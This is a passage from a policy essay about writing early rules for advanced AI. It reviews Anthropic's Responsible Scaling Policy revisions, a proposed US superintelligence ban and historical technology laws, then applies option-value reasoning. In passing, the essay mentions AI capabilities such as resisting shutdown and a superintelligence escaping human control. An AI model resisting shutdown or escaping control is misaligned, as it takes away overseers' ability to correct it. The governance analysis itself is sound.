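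Better technical knowledge would not have made the clause workable. Both companies knew far more about AI in 2026 than in 2019, yet the term had become harder to apply because actual systems were superb at some kinds of work and poor at others. The companies could have used fixed dates from the start, but that would have defeated the clause's purpose, which was to keep the most powerful systems out of an ordinary commercial licence whenever they arrived. The present contract is clear partly because it no longer tries to do this.

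### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has accounted for the knowledge problem from the beginning. When the company released the policy in September 2023, it promised not to build or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). It made if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated measure if a stated condition is met, without trying to predict what those models would be like or when they would come.

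The condition was a level of dangerous ability, and the measure was a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. In the 2025 version, for example, Anthropic had to apply ASL-3 if a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. ASL-3 meant strong defences against misuse and against theft of the model by criminals and other non-state attackers. A model able to give substantial help to a state weapons programme would probably need ASL-4, which the company promised to detail "in a future update".

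Anthropic had left this gap on purpose. In the post introducing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) explained that it was hard to specify the right safeguards for models several generations away, so it had defined the early levels in detail and hoped to define the later ones when it knew more. Someone who accepts the knowledge problem ought to do almost exactly this.

In March 2025 the company dropped its promise to define the tests for each new level by the time it had built models at the level below. It activated ASL-3 two months later, and when it rewrote the entire policy in February 2026, ASL-4 was still largely undefined.

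One reason Anthropic gave was that the conditions were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests does not prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. The condition for AI research was also hard to assess. Just before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and involved more subjective judgement than it would like.

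Anthropic had also hoped that by the time models reached the higher thresholds, everyone would see the danger and governments would require the same safeguards of all developers. Instead, politicians became more interested in competitiveness and growth, and the US federal government did little about safety.

That left safeguards that no company could achieve alone. RAND's SL5 security standard is meant to stop the most capable state hackers from stealing a model. RAND calls the standard "currently not possible" and thinks a company would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that it could comply easily, but decided this would undermine the spirit of the policy. It now publishes a list of what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, along with a more ambitious list of what the whole industry should do. It doesn't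 promise to follow the second list alone.

Parts of the old policy worked. The company credits it with pushing staff to develop classifiers, programs that read users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. ASL-3 proved feasible at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the European Union now require large developers to publish frameworks of this kind. The successful part of the policy was written in detail, about models only a generation or two away, which seems significant.

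Anthropic assessed its own biological safeguards and rated them slightly too favorably. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the company's first risk report, in February 2026, had failed to consider the platforms on which contractors give feedback on the models. Anthropic has since corrected its assessment of the risk at that time from very low to low.

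Critics of the rewrite say that competition drove it, not ignorance. They can quote Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which attributes the change to a "collective action problem" in which, if one developer paused while others pressed ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research institute the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), treats this as the main justification. It also mentions perverse incentives, since a company that must stop work if it finds its own model too dangerous has a strong reason to avoid that finding.

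The critics are mostly right, I think the old policy itself shows why.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy already had a rule for uncertainty: if the company could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it. Anthropic did this with ASL-3, when the required safeguards were practical. At the next level, the same rule would have required safeguards that nobody knew how to build, and so a halt of unknown length. A developer with no rivals could have accepted that. Uncertainty still mattered, though, because clear evidence of danger might have persuaded governments to stop all developers at once.

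Anthropic partly foresaw the difficulty. In 2023 it expected that no single company could put some of the later safeguards in place alone, and it trusted that governments would be coordinating by then. That was a forecast about how politicians and competitors would behave, a subject on which machine learning experts have no special authority.

The company has revised the policy four more times. As of December 2, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, from July, as the latest. Much of the revision deals with the threshold for automated research. Anthropic now considers this threshold met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the rate of AI progress. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if effective computing power normally grows ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold in a year.

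In April the company clarified that it meant the progress of AI as a whole, not the productivity of researchers. In July it added that a steady rate of progress would not count, even if progress would have slowed without AI's help. It concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discussed the changing definitions under the heading "The Rules Are Serious But Not Literal". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, raised a different worry in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that Anthropic's argument about the risk had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration well before full automation.

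Anthropic has also made clear that it may pause whenever it sees fit. In November 2026 it stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). A company can therefore drop a promise to delay and still delay, but a voluntary pause need not come with any conditions for ending it, whereas outsiders could in principle have used the old policy to work out what had to change before releases resumed. Anthropic plans to publish a further framework, on the pace of development, by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

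Better drafting might have prevented the retreat. The current version contains promises that depend on competitors, and Anthropic could have written these in 2023. If the company has a clear lead in highly capable models, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If all its rivals at that level have strong safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good. These promises are easier to keep than the old ones, but they require knowing what rivals are doing, and the company admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds.

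### What the superintelligence ban would cover

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the newest of these rules, and it has not become law. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Its definition has therefore had no practical effect yet, but it illustrates how hard it is to describe a system that does not exist.

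The summary from the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, covers AI that can "match or exceed" human performance over a broad range of tasks. Other descriptions set a higher bar. Cappelletti describes a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", and Sanders' office referred to systems that "surpass human intelligence" in a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*. An AI system exactly as good as a person would be illegal under the first wording and legal under the other two. The sponsors' summary also covers any system that someone could "easily" modify to reach the bar, so a developer would be responsible for what others might make of its model.

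The bill's list of forbidden traits is even broader. Del Schlangen pointed out in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026 that the bill defines six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that has even one of them. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development.

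Schlangen argues that this would outlaw today's leading AI systems. His best evidence is the sponsors' own announcement, when they introduced the bill, that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another trait on the list. He also cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were recently improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI's contribution to the research. The ban applies to a system that can automate research *or* greatly accelerate it, so by the sponsors' account current models would qualify even if a doubling doesn't count as "greatly" accelerating research.

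The sponsors' closest thing to an answer is that they also want to restrain current AI. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes a permanent ban paired with a temporary pause on advanced AI until a new regulator has set safety rules. The regulator would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown, which makes most sense if some systems already have them. On this reading, the wide coverage is deliberate and any mistake is in the name, because a voter who supports a ban on superintelligence may not realise that it extends to software people are using at work.

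However, this does not explain why a system with one of the traits should be permanently banned when a temporary pause would already cover it. In November, Casar spoke in favour of a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI, and thought it might attract Republican votes. When asked how it would work, he referred to the original bill. According to Schlangen, "recursive self-improvement" appears once in that bill and is not defined.

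Banning precursors makes sense because inspectors can look for them before anyone has built a superintelligence. But nearly any impressive AI system "could lead to" superintelligence. Sharper drafting would help more here than in the other cases, since the sponsors could agree on one threshold and decide openly whether current models exceed it. A precise trigger for automated research would be much harder to write. Anthropic, with full access to its own models and staff, needed three wordings of its threshold in less than five months.

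### Which mistakes were about technology?

The errors in these rules fall into wrong measures, undefined triggers, and wrong forecasts of what other people would do.

| Rule | Mistaken assumption | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Dangerous models will cost over $100 million to train | Wrong measure |
| EU proposal of 2021 | An AI system's purpose determines its risk | Wrong measure |
| EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP | A fixed amount of computation will keep picking out the riskiest models, and officials will update it in time if not | Wrong measure; wrong forecast |
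| AGI clause | The parties will know AGI when they see it | Undefined trigger, then a wrong measure (profit) |
| Responsible Scaling Policy | Tests will settle when a model crosses a threshold, and governments will act by then | Undefined trigger; wrong forecast |
| Superintelligence ban | The listed traits separate future systems from current ones | Undefined trigger |

The wrong measures come closest to what Ball fears, because the drafters would have done better if they had known how cheap training would become. But some of the relevant facts were available when they wrote. GPT-3 existed before the European proposal, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was on sale before California's legislators voted.

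The problems with the undefined triggers came more often from wording and interests than from a lack of knowledge. No experiment could have shown whether "most economically valuable work" includes plumbing. Anthropic's biological threshold is a partial exception, because its wording was fairly clear but the company lacked a good enough test. Anthropic had working models to examine by then, though, so its ignorance lasted well after the systems had arrived.

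The forecasts about other people pose the most difficulty for both sides. A defender of the objection can fairly reply that its first premise covers who will control the systems and how people will use them, as well as the technology itself. If so, Anthropic's misplaced trust in governments is a clear example of the knowledge problem. But it is a poor argument for waiting, because an official who waits until 2030 will still have to guess what governments will do next, even after seeing what they did in the 2020s.

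## What happens to early rules that turn out to be wrong?

A mistaken early rule does lasting damage only if people cannot get rid of it, and how easily they can has varied widely among older technology laws. Engineers made the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 largely irrelevant by the end of the 1990s, and Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 after eight years. But a 1986 rule about old emails is still law, although the Justice Department conceded in 2015 that it no longer made sense.

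### How a rule becomes entrenched

Repealing a law usually takes more agreement than leaving it alone. In the United States, a repeal has to get through committees, the House, the Senate (where most bills need 60 of the 100 votes) and the president, and any of these can stop it. The political scientist George Tsebelis calls people and bodies with this power "veto players". He argues that policy changes less when there are more of them and their views are further apart. The original law had to get past the same veto players, but once it has passed, any of them can keep it in place. A rule that could not pass today may survive for decades because its critics cannot agree on a replacement.

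Companies also make investments that depend on a rule. Suppose a law allows only licensed companies to train very large models, and one company spends $200 million on secure buildings and compliance staff to get its licence. Repeal would let competitors enter without that expense, so the company may defend the law even if it originally opposed it. This is a case of path dependence, the tendency of early choices to make later alternatives harder to adopt. It can happen without lobbying, because engineers have designed their products to fit the rule and would have to start again if it changed.

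The people who gain from a rule tend to be few, well organised and aware of what they stand to lose, while the people it harms are often numerous and each lose too little to bother writing to a legislator. The economist Mancur Olson made this argument about interest groups in 1965. It also applies to government agencies, which rarely volunteer to give up a convenient power.

Once an early rule is in force, officials write detailed regulations under it, judges decide what its disputed words mean, and legislators borrow its definitions for other laws. After 20 years, anyone who wants to delete a bad definition has to work out what else depends on it.

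All of this slows formal change, but people also change rules informally. Prosecutors ignore an outdated offence, or a new minister reads an old statute more generously than the last one did. AI enforcement could end much of this. *AGI and Lock-in* mostly considers a government determined to make its values last, but also describes it as plausible that values would stabilise with little deliberate effort if people stopped dying of old age, no disruptive new technology remained to be invented, and AI systems could be reliably given any goal.

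Strict enforcement can also help get rid of a bad rule. Ulysses Grant said in his 1869 inaugural address that he knew no better way to get a bad law repealed than to enforce it strictly, since voters put up with a foolish law more easily when nobody applies it. This only works if the voters can still change the law. *AGI and Lock-in* allows for institutions that are stable against everything except the decisions of certain people. For example, a legislature could in principle have AI systems that enforce its rules to the letter and accept every amendment it passes. A bad rule would then last until the legislature acted, which might still be a long time.

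### Bypassed: the Audio Home Recording Act

In the 1980s electronics companies began selling digital audio tape recorders, which could make perfect copies of a recording and perfect copies of those copies. According to DisCo's *The D.C. Circuit Rejects Sweeping Interpretation of Audio Home Recording Act*, a post on a technology trade group's blog, the music industry considered this an existential threat. Congress responded in 1992 by requiring digital recorders to contain a system that allowed copies of an original but not copies of those copies. Manufacturers also had to pay a royalty on each machine and on blank tapes and discs.

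The Act applied only to machines whose recording function was designed or marketed mainly for copying music. In 1998 Diamond launched the Rio, an MP3 player that held about an hour of music copied from a computer. The record companies sued because the Rio lacked the copying controls, and they lost. Judge O'Scannlain (1999) explained in *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc* that the Act covered copies made from objects that contain only sounds, such as compact discs. A hard drive also contains programs, so the Act did not cover a device that copied from one. It did not cover computers either, because their main purpose is not to copy music.

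A lower court had worried that this reading would make the Act ineffective, because anyone could evade the controls by passing music through a computer first. O'Scannlain accepted that this might be true but thought the Act had been "expressly designed to create this loophole". He added that the required controls would have been worse than useless in a Rio, because MP3 files generally carried no copyright codes and the technical standard required recorders to mark such files as originals, which other machines could then copy without limit.

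Winter and Bullock use this law as their example of failed anticipation and write that the arrival of the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. This is slightly unfair to Congress, because millions of Americans already owned computers in 1992, and the Senate committee discussed them in its report on the bill and deliberately excluded them. Legislators failed to foresee that compression would shrink music files twelvefold while the internet let people exchange them. The failure was therefore partly ignorance and partly a choice that became much more important than anyone expected.

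The case is also awkward for people who fear entrenchment. The Act is still in force, but it did not stop anyone from building the iPod or the smartphone. Its beneficiaries did try to revive it. According to DisCo, a federal appeals court in Washington rejected an interpretation that would have extended the fees and controls to products such as laptops and smartphones. But the losers were mostly the record companies, which had less protection than they thought. This kind of failure would be more serious with a safety rule, because the danger would remain.

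### Corrected: the Atomic Energy Act

In August 1946, a year after Hiroshima, Congress gave the federal government a monopoly on nuclear technology. Private companies could not own reactors or the uranium to fuel them, and officials could not share nuclear secrets with any other country, including Britain and Canada, which had helped build the bomb. The law set rules for civilian nuclear power before anyone had generated electricity from a reactor. Its supporters expected secrecy to preserve the American lead, and most thought commercial power was far away.

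The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, and Britain followed in 1952. In December 1951, engineers in Idaho had lit four light bulbs with power from an experimental reactor. By 1953 other countries were planning nuclear power stations, and American manufacturers feared that the government's monopoly on reactors would leave them behind. Congress rewrote the law in August 1954. The new law let companies build and own reactors under a federal licence, and let the government share civilian technology with countries that signed an agreement.

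Several of the usual obstacles were missing. No private company had built its business around the monopoly, and the companies with the most at stake wanted to enter the industry. The commission that ran the monopoly wanted industrial partners. Congress had a standing joint committee whose members had spent years learning the subject, and one party held the presidency and both chambers. Even so, senators who favoured publicly owned power filibustered the bill.

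When Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, it also allowed for its own mistakes. The Act stated that the effects of civilian atomic energy could not yet be determined, and that any legislation would "necessarily be subject to revision from time to time". It also required the Atomic Energy Commission to report to the president, with proposals for new legislation, once a civilian use became practical. These provisions did not force anyone to change the law, but they made revision an expected step, so its supporters did not have to begin by proving that the original law had failed.

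The 1954 Act did not correct everything. Under both versions of the law, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even a private citizen who has never seen a classified document. In 1979 the government relied on this rule to delay an article about the hydrogen bomb in the magazine *The Progressive* by several months. Close cooperation with Britain on weapons did not resume until 1958. Congress also made a new mistake in the 1954 Act by giving one commission the job of both promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety. It separated those jobs 20 years later.

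Eight years is quick for a major statute, but it would be far too slow if AI changed as much in that time as other technologies do in several decades.

### Durable: the 14-day limit on embryo research

In 1984 a British committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed that scientists should not keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. At around day 15 the primitive streak appears, a faint line that marks where the body will form. Until then the embryo can split into twins, and it has no trace of a nervous system. Laboratory embryos at the time survived for little more than a week, so the limit did not prevent any experiment that scientists could do.

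Parliament put the limit into law in 1990, and about a dozen countries eventually adopted it. Many scientists and regulators credit it with making the research politically possible. This is plausible, because in 1985 the House of Commons had voted 238 to 66 for a bill to ban embryo research, although opponents stopped it from becoming law. A clear limit gave undecided members an option between a ban and no restriction.

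It took until 2016 for two teams, in Cambridge and New York, to grow human embryos for 12 or 13 days, and they stopped because of the 14-day limit. Scientists had new reasons to want more time, since some miscarriages and birth defects begin in the third and fourth weeks. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed longer experiments from its list of prohibited work and recommended judging them case by case. Advisers to the Dutch government proposed a 28-day limit in 2023, and the British regulator backed the same limit in 2024.

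The 14-day limit on embryo research is the best example in favor of early rules. The committee that proposed it knew little about future laboratory methods, but it did not need to, because embryologists had already used preserved specimens to study what happens in the third week. The limit was also easy to check, since doing so only required counting days. An equally good rule for superintelligence would have to be based on a feature of the technology that people understand now and that will still matter later. The amount of computation used in training seemed to be such a feature, but it has held up much less well than the 14-day limit.

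But the limit's long life is weaker evidence of its strength than it seems. For 32 years it hardly restricted scientists' work, and within five years of the first experiments it cut short, the field's main professional body had relaxed its position. Biologists can now also build structures from stem cells that resemble embryos of about that age. Because these are made without egg or sperm, laws written about embryos may not cover them, and a rule that has lasted four decades may still end up like the tape recorder law.

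### Entrenched: the Electronic Communications Privacy Act

In 1986 people read email by dialling in to a server and downloading their messages. Storage was scarce, and Congress treated any message left on a server for more than 180 days as abandoned, according to *Email Privacy Act* (2016), the House Judiciary Committee's report on a reform bill. To get newer messages, police needed a warrant, which required them to show a judge probable cause that a crime had occurred. They could get older ones with a subpoena or a court order, which are easier to obtain, as long as they told the customer at some point.

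When storage became cheap, people began to keep their most important correspondence on servers for years, the opposite of what the statute had assumed. According to Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* (2026), Congress had expected the statute to last one decade, or perhaps two, before it needed an update. Members have introduced reform bills in every Congress for the past 15 years.

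By 2015 hardly anyone defended treating older email differently from newer email. Testifying for the Justice Department, Tyrangiel (2015, *Statement of Elana Tyrangiel*) agreed that there was "no principled basis" for it. But the department did not want to need a warrant in every case. Its lawyers also bring civil cases, for example against a landlord who sends racist messages to tenants, and they cannot get a warrant in such a case because no crime need have occurred. If the landlord denies that the account is his, the email or phone company may be the only source of the messages. This concern is reasonable, and it shows how a rule can outlive its justification because an agency has found another use for it.

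In April 2016 the House committee approved the reform bill by 28 votes to 0, and the full House passed it by 419 to 0. The Senate version died in committee, where Jeff Sessions and some other Republicans led the opposition, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Congress Can't Seem to Fix This 30-Year-Old Law*. The House passed the bill again in early 2017, but it still did not become law. Members introduced another version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Email Privacy Act* (2026), in May 2026.

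The amendment history in the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* lists 14 separate laws that changed the section containing the 180-day rule from 1988 to 2018, so Congress did find time to revisit this part of the statute. None of those laws removed the rule, and in 2001 Congress even extended it from electronic messages to stored voice messages.

Judges and officials have done more to correct it. In 2010 a federal appeals court ruled that the constitution required a warrant for email, in a case where investigators had obtained 27,000 of a suspect's emails without one. The Justice Department soon began to get warrants for email in all criminal cases and made this its official policy in 2013, though no other appeals court had ruled the same way by the time of the House committee's report. In 2018 the Supreme Court required a warrant for a week or more of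 phone location records. In June 2026 it extended constitutional protection to a few hours of such data, according to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026).

So the faulty rule survives in the statute but has lost much of its practical effect in criminal cases. That protection is fragile. Senator Ron Wyden points out in *Davidson introduces bill to require warrants to access Americans' emails* (2026), a statement from the Office of Rep. Warren Davidson, that only one appeals court decision keeps the government out of everyone's old emails. Courts are also slow to correct faulty rules. Police obtained the warrant behind the 2026 ruling in 2019, and in the meantime the company holding the data had changed its service so much that it could no longer answer warrants of that kind.

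Much of the rest of the statute has held up reasonably well. It now governs access to data held by OpenAI, a kind of company that nobody had in mind in 1986. Pell and Salgado's Brookings paper, *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (2026), calls for a single warrant requirement for the content of messages and argues that the statute needs selective updates, not replacement. But it also describes the rules on stored content as "frozen in time" and predicts that they will suit AI even less well than they suit cloud storage.

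### Locking in a decision not to regulate

A government that has made no rules can act later only if it keeps the power to do so, and critics of early rules often assume it will when they treat having no rule as the cautious choice. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most laws aimed at AI for ten years. The Senate removed this part of the bill on July 1, by 99 votes to 1.

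Supporters of the bar had a serious argument that a company selling the same model everywhere cannot easily follow 50 rulebooks. It may build to the strictest one, which would spread a single state's mistake across the country. But the bar was itself an early rule, and it relied on a bold forecast that until 2035 either existing law could handle any problem that arose or Congress would deal with it. That was a lot to expect of Congress, which has not managed to change a rule about old emails in 40 years.

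The bar would also have become entrenched in the same ways as any other rule. Companies would have designed their products and contracts on the assumption that state duties did not apply. Some of the world's richest companies would have had a reason to defend it, and judges would have spent years deciding which laws counted as laws about AI. The ten-year limit worked as a sunset clause, a provision that ends a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it, but by 2035 the beneficiaries might have been powerful enough to secure a renewal. States that try different rules produce evidence about which ones work, so by preventing those trials the bar would have reduced the knowledge people hoped to gain by waiting.

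Attempts to override the states continued after that vote. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the privacy group EPIC has contested every such federal move since then and argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase a state law. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, published a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft would also write some existing federal programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework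 that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026).

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard is possible. Congress would not lock in a decision not to regulate if it replaced state rules with an adequate federal standard, so the risk of overriding them depends heavily on what replaces them. The length of the override also matters. Three years might cover the whole period in which a state's decision could make a difference, even though it sounds much safer than ten, if superintelligence could arrive within a couple of years of automated AI research, as Ball now thinks possible.

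### Do early AI rules bind too little?

Unlike the email rule, most early rules for AI have had the problem of not lasting. President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which made companies report training runs above 10^26 operations, less than 15 months after it was issued. OpenAI and Microsoft have dropped their AGI clause, and Anthropic has rewritten its scaling policy. The main exception is the European compute threshold, which officials have not changed.

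This fits the idea of veto players quite well. A president can revoke an order with a signature, a company can amend its own policy, and two companies can renegotiate a contract in private, but the European Commission has to consider member states that disagree before it changes the threshold. Rules that one or two parties can change alone have been equally easy to correct and to abandon.

The greater danger for a rule about superintelligence may be that people revise it once it starts to constrain them. A promise to stop when a model becomes dangerous is useful only if it holds when stopping is expensive, which is when the people who made it most want to revise it. The 14-day limit on embryo research came under pressure soon after it began to prevent experiments, although nobody stood to lose a market worth billions of dollars.

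Future rules may not be as easy to undo. The AI rules that people have dropped were only a few years old, and people carried them out. In the older cases, too, correction depended on people who could be persuaded or found a way around the wording. Justice Department lawyers chose to get warrants that the email statute did not require, and Diamond's engineers built a device, the Rio, that the recording law's definition did not cover. An AI system that applied the email rule exactly as written would not have sought the warrants, and one that enforced the purpose of the recording law as the record companies understood it might have blocked the Rio.

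AI enforcement could also make rules more fragile. A president who wants thousands of officials to stop applying a law has to deal with delays, leaks and refusals, but might need only one instruction to change what an AI system enforces. How long a rule lasts would then depend largely on who is allowed to give that instruction, so a legislature has to decide this before it hands enforcement to AI, even if it leaves nearly everything else open.

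## How much is it worth to wait for better information?

When waiting will bring better information, it is worth more to wait on decisions that are harder to undo. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open in this way option value. The most precise argument for delaying rules about superintelligence rests on option value, but it holds only under certain conditions, and the same reasoning can also support early restraint.

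### Where option value comes from

Suppose a government could build a road worth 10 through an old forest. The forest will turn out to be worth either 0 or 18 to later generations, with equal odds. Its average worth is 9, so a planner who compares the averages will build the road. But if biologists will find out next year what the forest is worth, the government can wait and then keep the forest if it is worth 18 or build the road if the forest is worth 0. Waiting is therefore worth the average of 18 and 10, which is 14, minus whatever is lost by going a year without the road.

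The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument about wilderness in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974) applied the same reasoning to a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace an uncertain value with its average choose the irreversible act too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. A government can use what biologists later learn about a forest only if it hasn't already cut the forest down.

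The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis explains that the argument applies only when there is uncertainty, an irreversible act and a chance to learn. If the biologists were never going to find anything out, waiting would only delay the road. The OECD also points out that policies can have irreversible costs, for example when people buy equipment that has only one use. A law that makes AI companies put up special buildings is therefore partly irreversible, even if the legislature repeals it a year later.

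Economists have argued about how general the result is. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, argues that it holds more widely than most of them had recognised, but that it can fail when people strongly prefer to keep their consumption steady over time. Most of the doubts concern choices about how much of something to do, such as how much to pollute, rather than all-or-nothing choices like the road.

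### A worked example

Suppose future AI systems will be of type A with probability 0.6, and otherwise of type B. The two types could be the two ways Ball thinks models may come to learn new skills. The right rule for the type that arrives is worth 100 and the wrong one is worth 0. A legislature that writes the rule for type A today gets 60 on average.

If it waits, it learns the truth in time with probability *q* and writes the right rule. Otherwise the systems arrive first and it writes a hurried rule worth 20, a figure I have assumed. Waiting is worth 100*q* + 20(1 − *q*), or 20 + 80*q*, which is more than 60 only if *q* is above 0.5.

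The calculation so far assumes that an early mistake can't be corrected. Suppose instead that a legislature that discovers it has the wrong rule replaces it with probability *r*. It starts with the wrong rule 40% of the time, so the chance of correction adds 0.4 × 100 × *q* × *r*, and deciding now is worth 60 + 40*qr*. Waiting is then better only if *q* is greater than 1/(2 − *r*). If legislatures correct half of the mistakes they discover, *q* has to be above two thirds. If they correct all of them, waiting is never better, because a legislature that starts with its best guess will end up with the right rule whenever one that waited would have.

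The answer is sensitive to the other numbers too:

| Assumptions | Value of deciding now | Waiting wins if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|
| As above, with no corrections | 60 | 0.5 |
| Half of discovered mistakes corrected | 60 + 20*q* | 0.67 |
| All discovered mistakes corrected | 60 + 40*q* | Never |
| No corrections, 70% confidence in type A | 70 | 0.63 |
| No corrections, hurried rule worth 50 | 60 | 0.2 |
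| No corrections, wrong rule does harm worth −50 | 40 | 0.25 |
| No corrections, four equally likely types | 25 | 0.06 |

The knowledge problem objection is strongest when there are many possibilities. With four equally likely types, a guess is worth so little that even a small chance of learning the truth justifies waiting. Roughly the same is true of rules for forks nobody has thought of yet.

The case for waiting is weaker at 60 or 70% confidence, which Ball considers too low to justify imposing a policy on others. In the example, a legislature with that much confidence should wait only if it will probably learn the truth in time, and the probability required rises with its confidence.

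### Rules that affect what people learn

In the example, *q* is the same with or without a rule, but a rule can make people less likely to discover that it is wrong. Ball's best illustration is the US Food and Drug Administration. He argues that its clinical trial system is designed on the assumption that a disease takes the same form across a large population, so companies test a drug on many people and report the average result. Many cancers now look more like individual failures of complicated biological systems, and a treatment designed for one patient is hard to test this way. An agency that requires average results will also collect little evidence that it should require something else. If a rule stops people from learning altogether, deciding now is worth 60 even if the rule is easy to repeal, because nobody finds out that it needs repealing.

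A rule can also make learning more likely. Suppose *q* is only 0.4. Waiting is then worth 52, so betting on type A looks better. But suppose a duty to report accidents and test results would raise *q* to 0.6. If the legislature imposes the duty and waits on everything else, its position is worth 68, and it hasn't bet on either type. This beats both the detailed early rule and doing nothing, as long as the duty's burdens reduce that value by less than 8.

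### Which act is irreversible?

Building superintelligence may be the irreversible act, but people who cite option value against early rules treat the law as the irreversible act. For Arrow and Fisher, waiting meant leaving the wilderness alone, and they concluded that an efficient policy "will generally involve some restriction of the activity". A government that postpones regulation while companies keep building is not waiting in this sense, because the activity that may be irreversible continues.

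On this reading, option value favours restraint in building superintelligence, because people could repeal a ban but could not regain control of a superintelligence that had escaped. The ban might still last decades too long, as the American rule about old emails has.

There are good objections to this. Delay also causes irreversible losses, such as the deaths of people whose diseases AI would have cured. And restraint keeps the choice open only if everyone who could build the system holds back. A country that stops while a rival continues may lose both the benefits and its say in what happens.

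It is also hard to know which act to restrain. Companies build AI in many small steps, most of which they can reverse by withdrawing a model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, expects people to gradually lose the ability to change course, though he still finds it useful to speak of a point of no return. Option value is a reason to stop before that point, but it doesn't help people recognise when they are approaching it.

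Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied a gradual version of the problem in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, a new technology makes many sectors of the economy more productive and improves faster than the technology it replaces. It may also cause a disaster, for example through misuse. Nobody knows at the start whether it will, but each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is dangerous. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that have adopted the technology cannot switch back to the old one.

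The best policy in this model is to adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster. Faster technical progress makes slower adoption optimal if the damage from a disaster is proportional to the technology's productivity. Adopting a year earlier brings another year of gains, but in a sector that cannot abandon the technology later, it also risks a harm that grows with the technology. Companies adopt too quickly because they do not bear all of the damage. A single tax on every sector would help but would generally not be enough, because sectors differ in how much damage they could do.

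This argument supports restraint under uncertainty, and it counters the common assumption that a technology that promises more should spread sooner. But it applies more to using AI in banks or hospitals than to building it. It doesn't fit a system that becomes dangerous inside the company developing it before anyone adopts it, or a disaster that leaves nobody to learn from it. And if people learn about a technology's harms mainly by using it, some early use is worth the risk as an experiment.

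### Tegmark and Ball on learning from mistakes

In November 2025 the podcaster Liron Shapira hosted *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate about banning superintelligence. Tegmark, an MIT physicist, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, whose statement calls for a ban until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably". The ban is therefore itself a way of waiting for information.

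Tegmark accepted that learning from mistakes had worked for fire and cars, and thought it would work for most uses of AI. But he argued that technology eventually becomes so powerful that one mistake is too many, as with hydrogen bombs, which nobody proposes to sell to the public and regulate only after a nuclear winter. Ball agreed that lawsuits can't remedy such a disaster, and called extreme risks a classic reason for other kinds of public policy.

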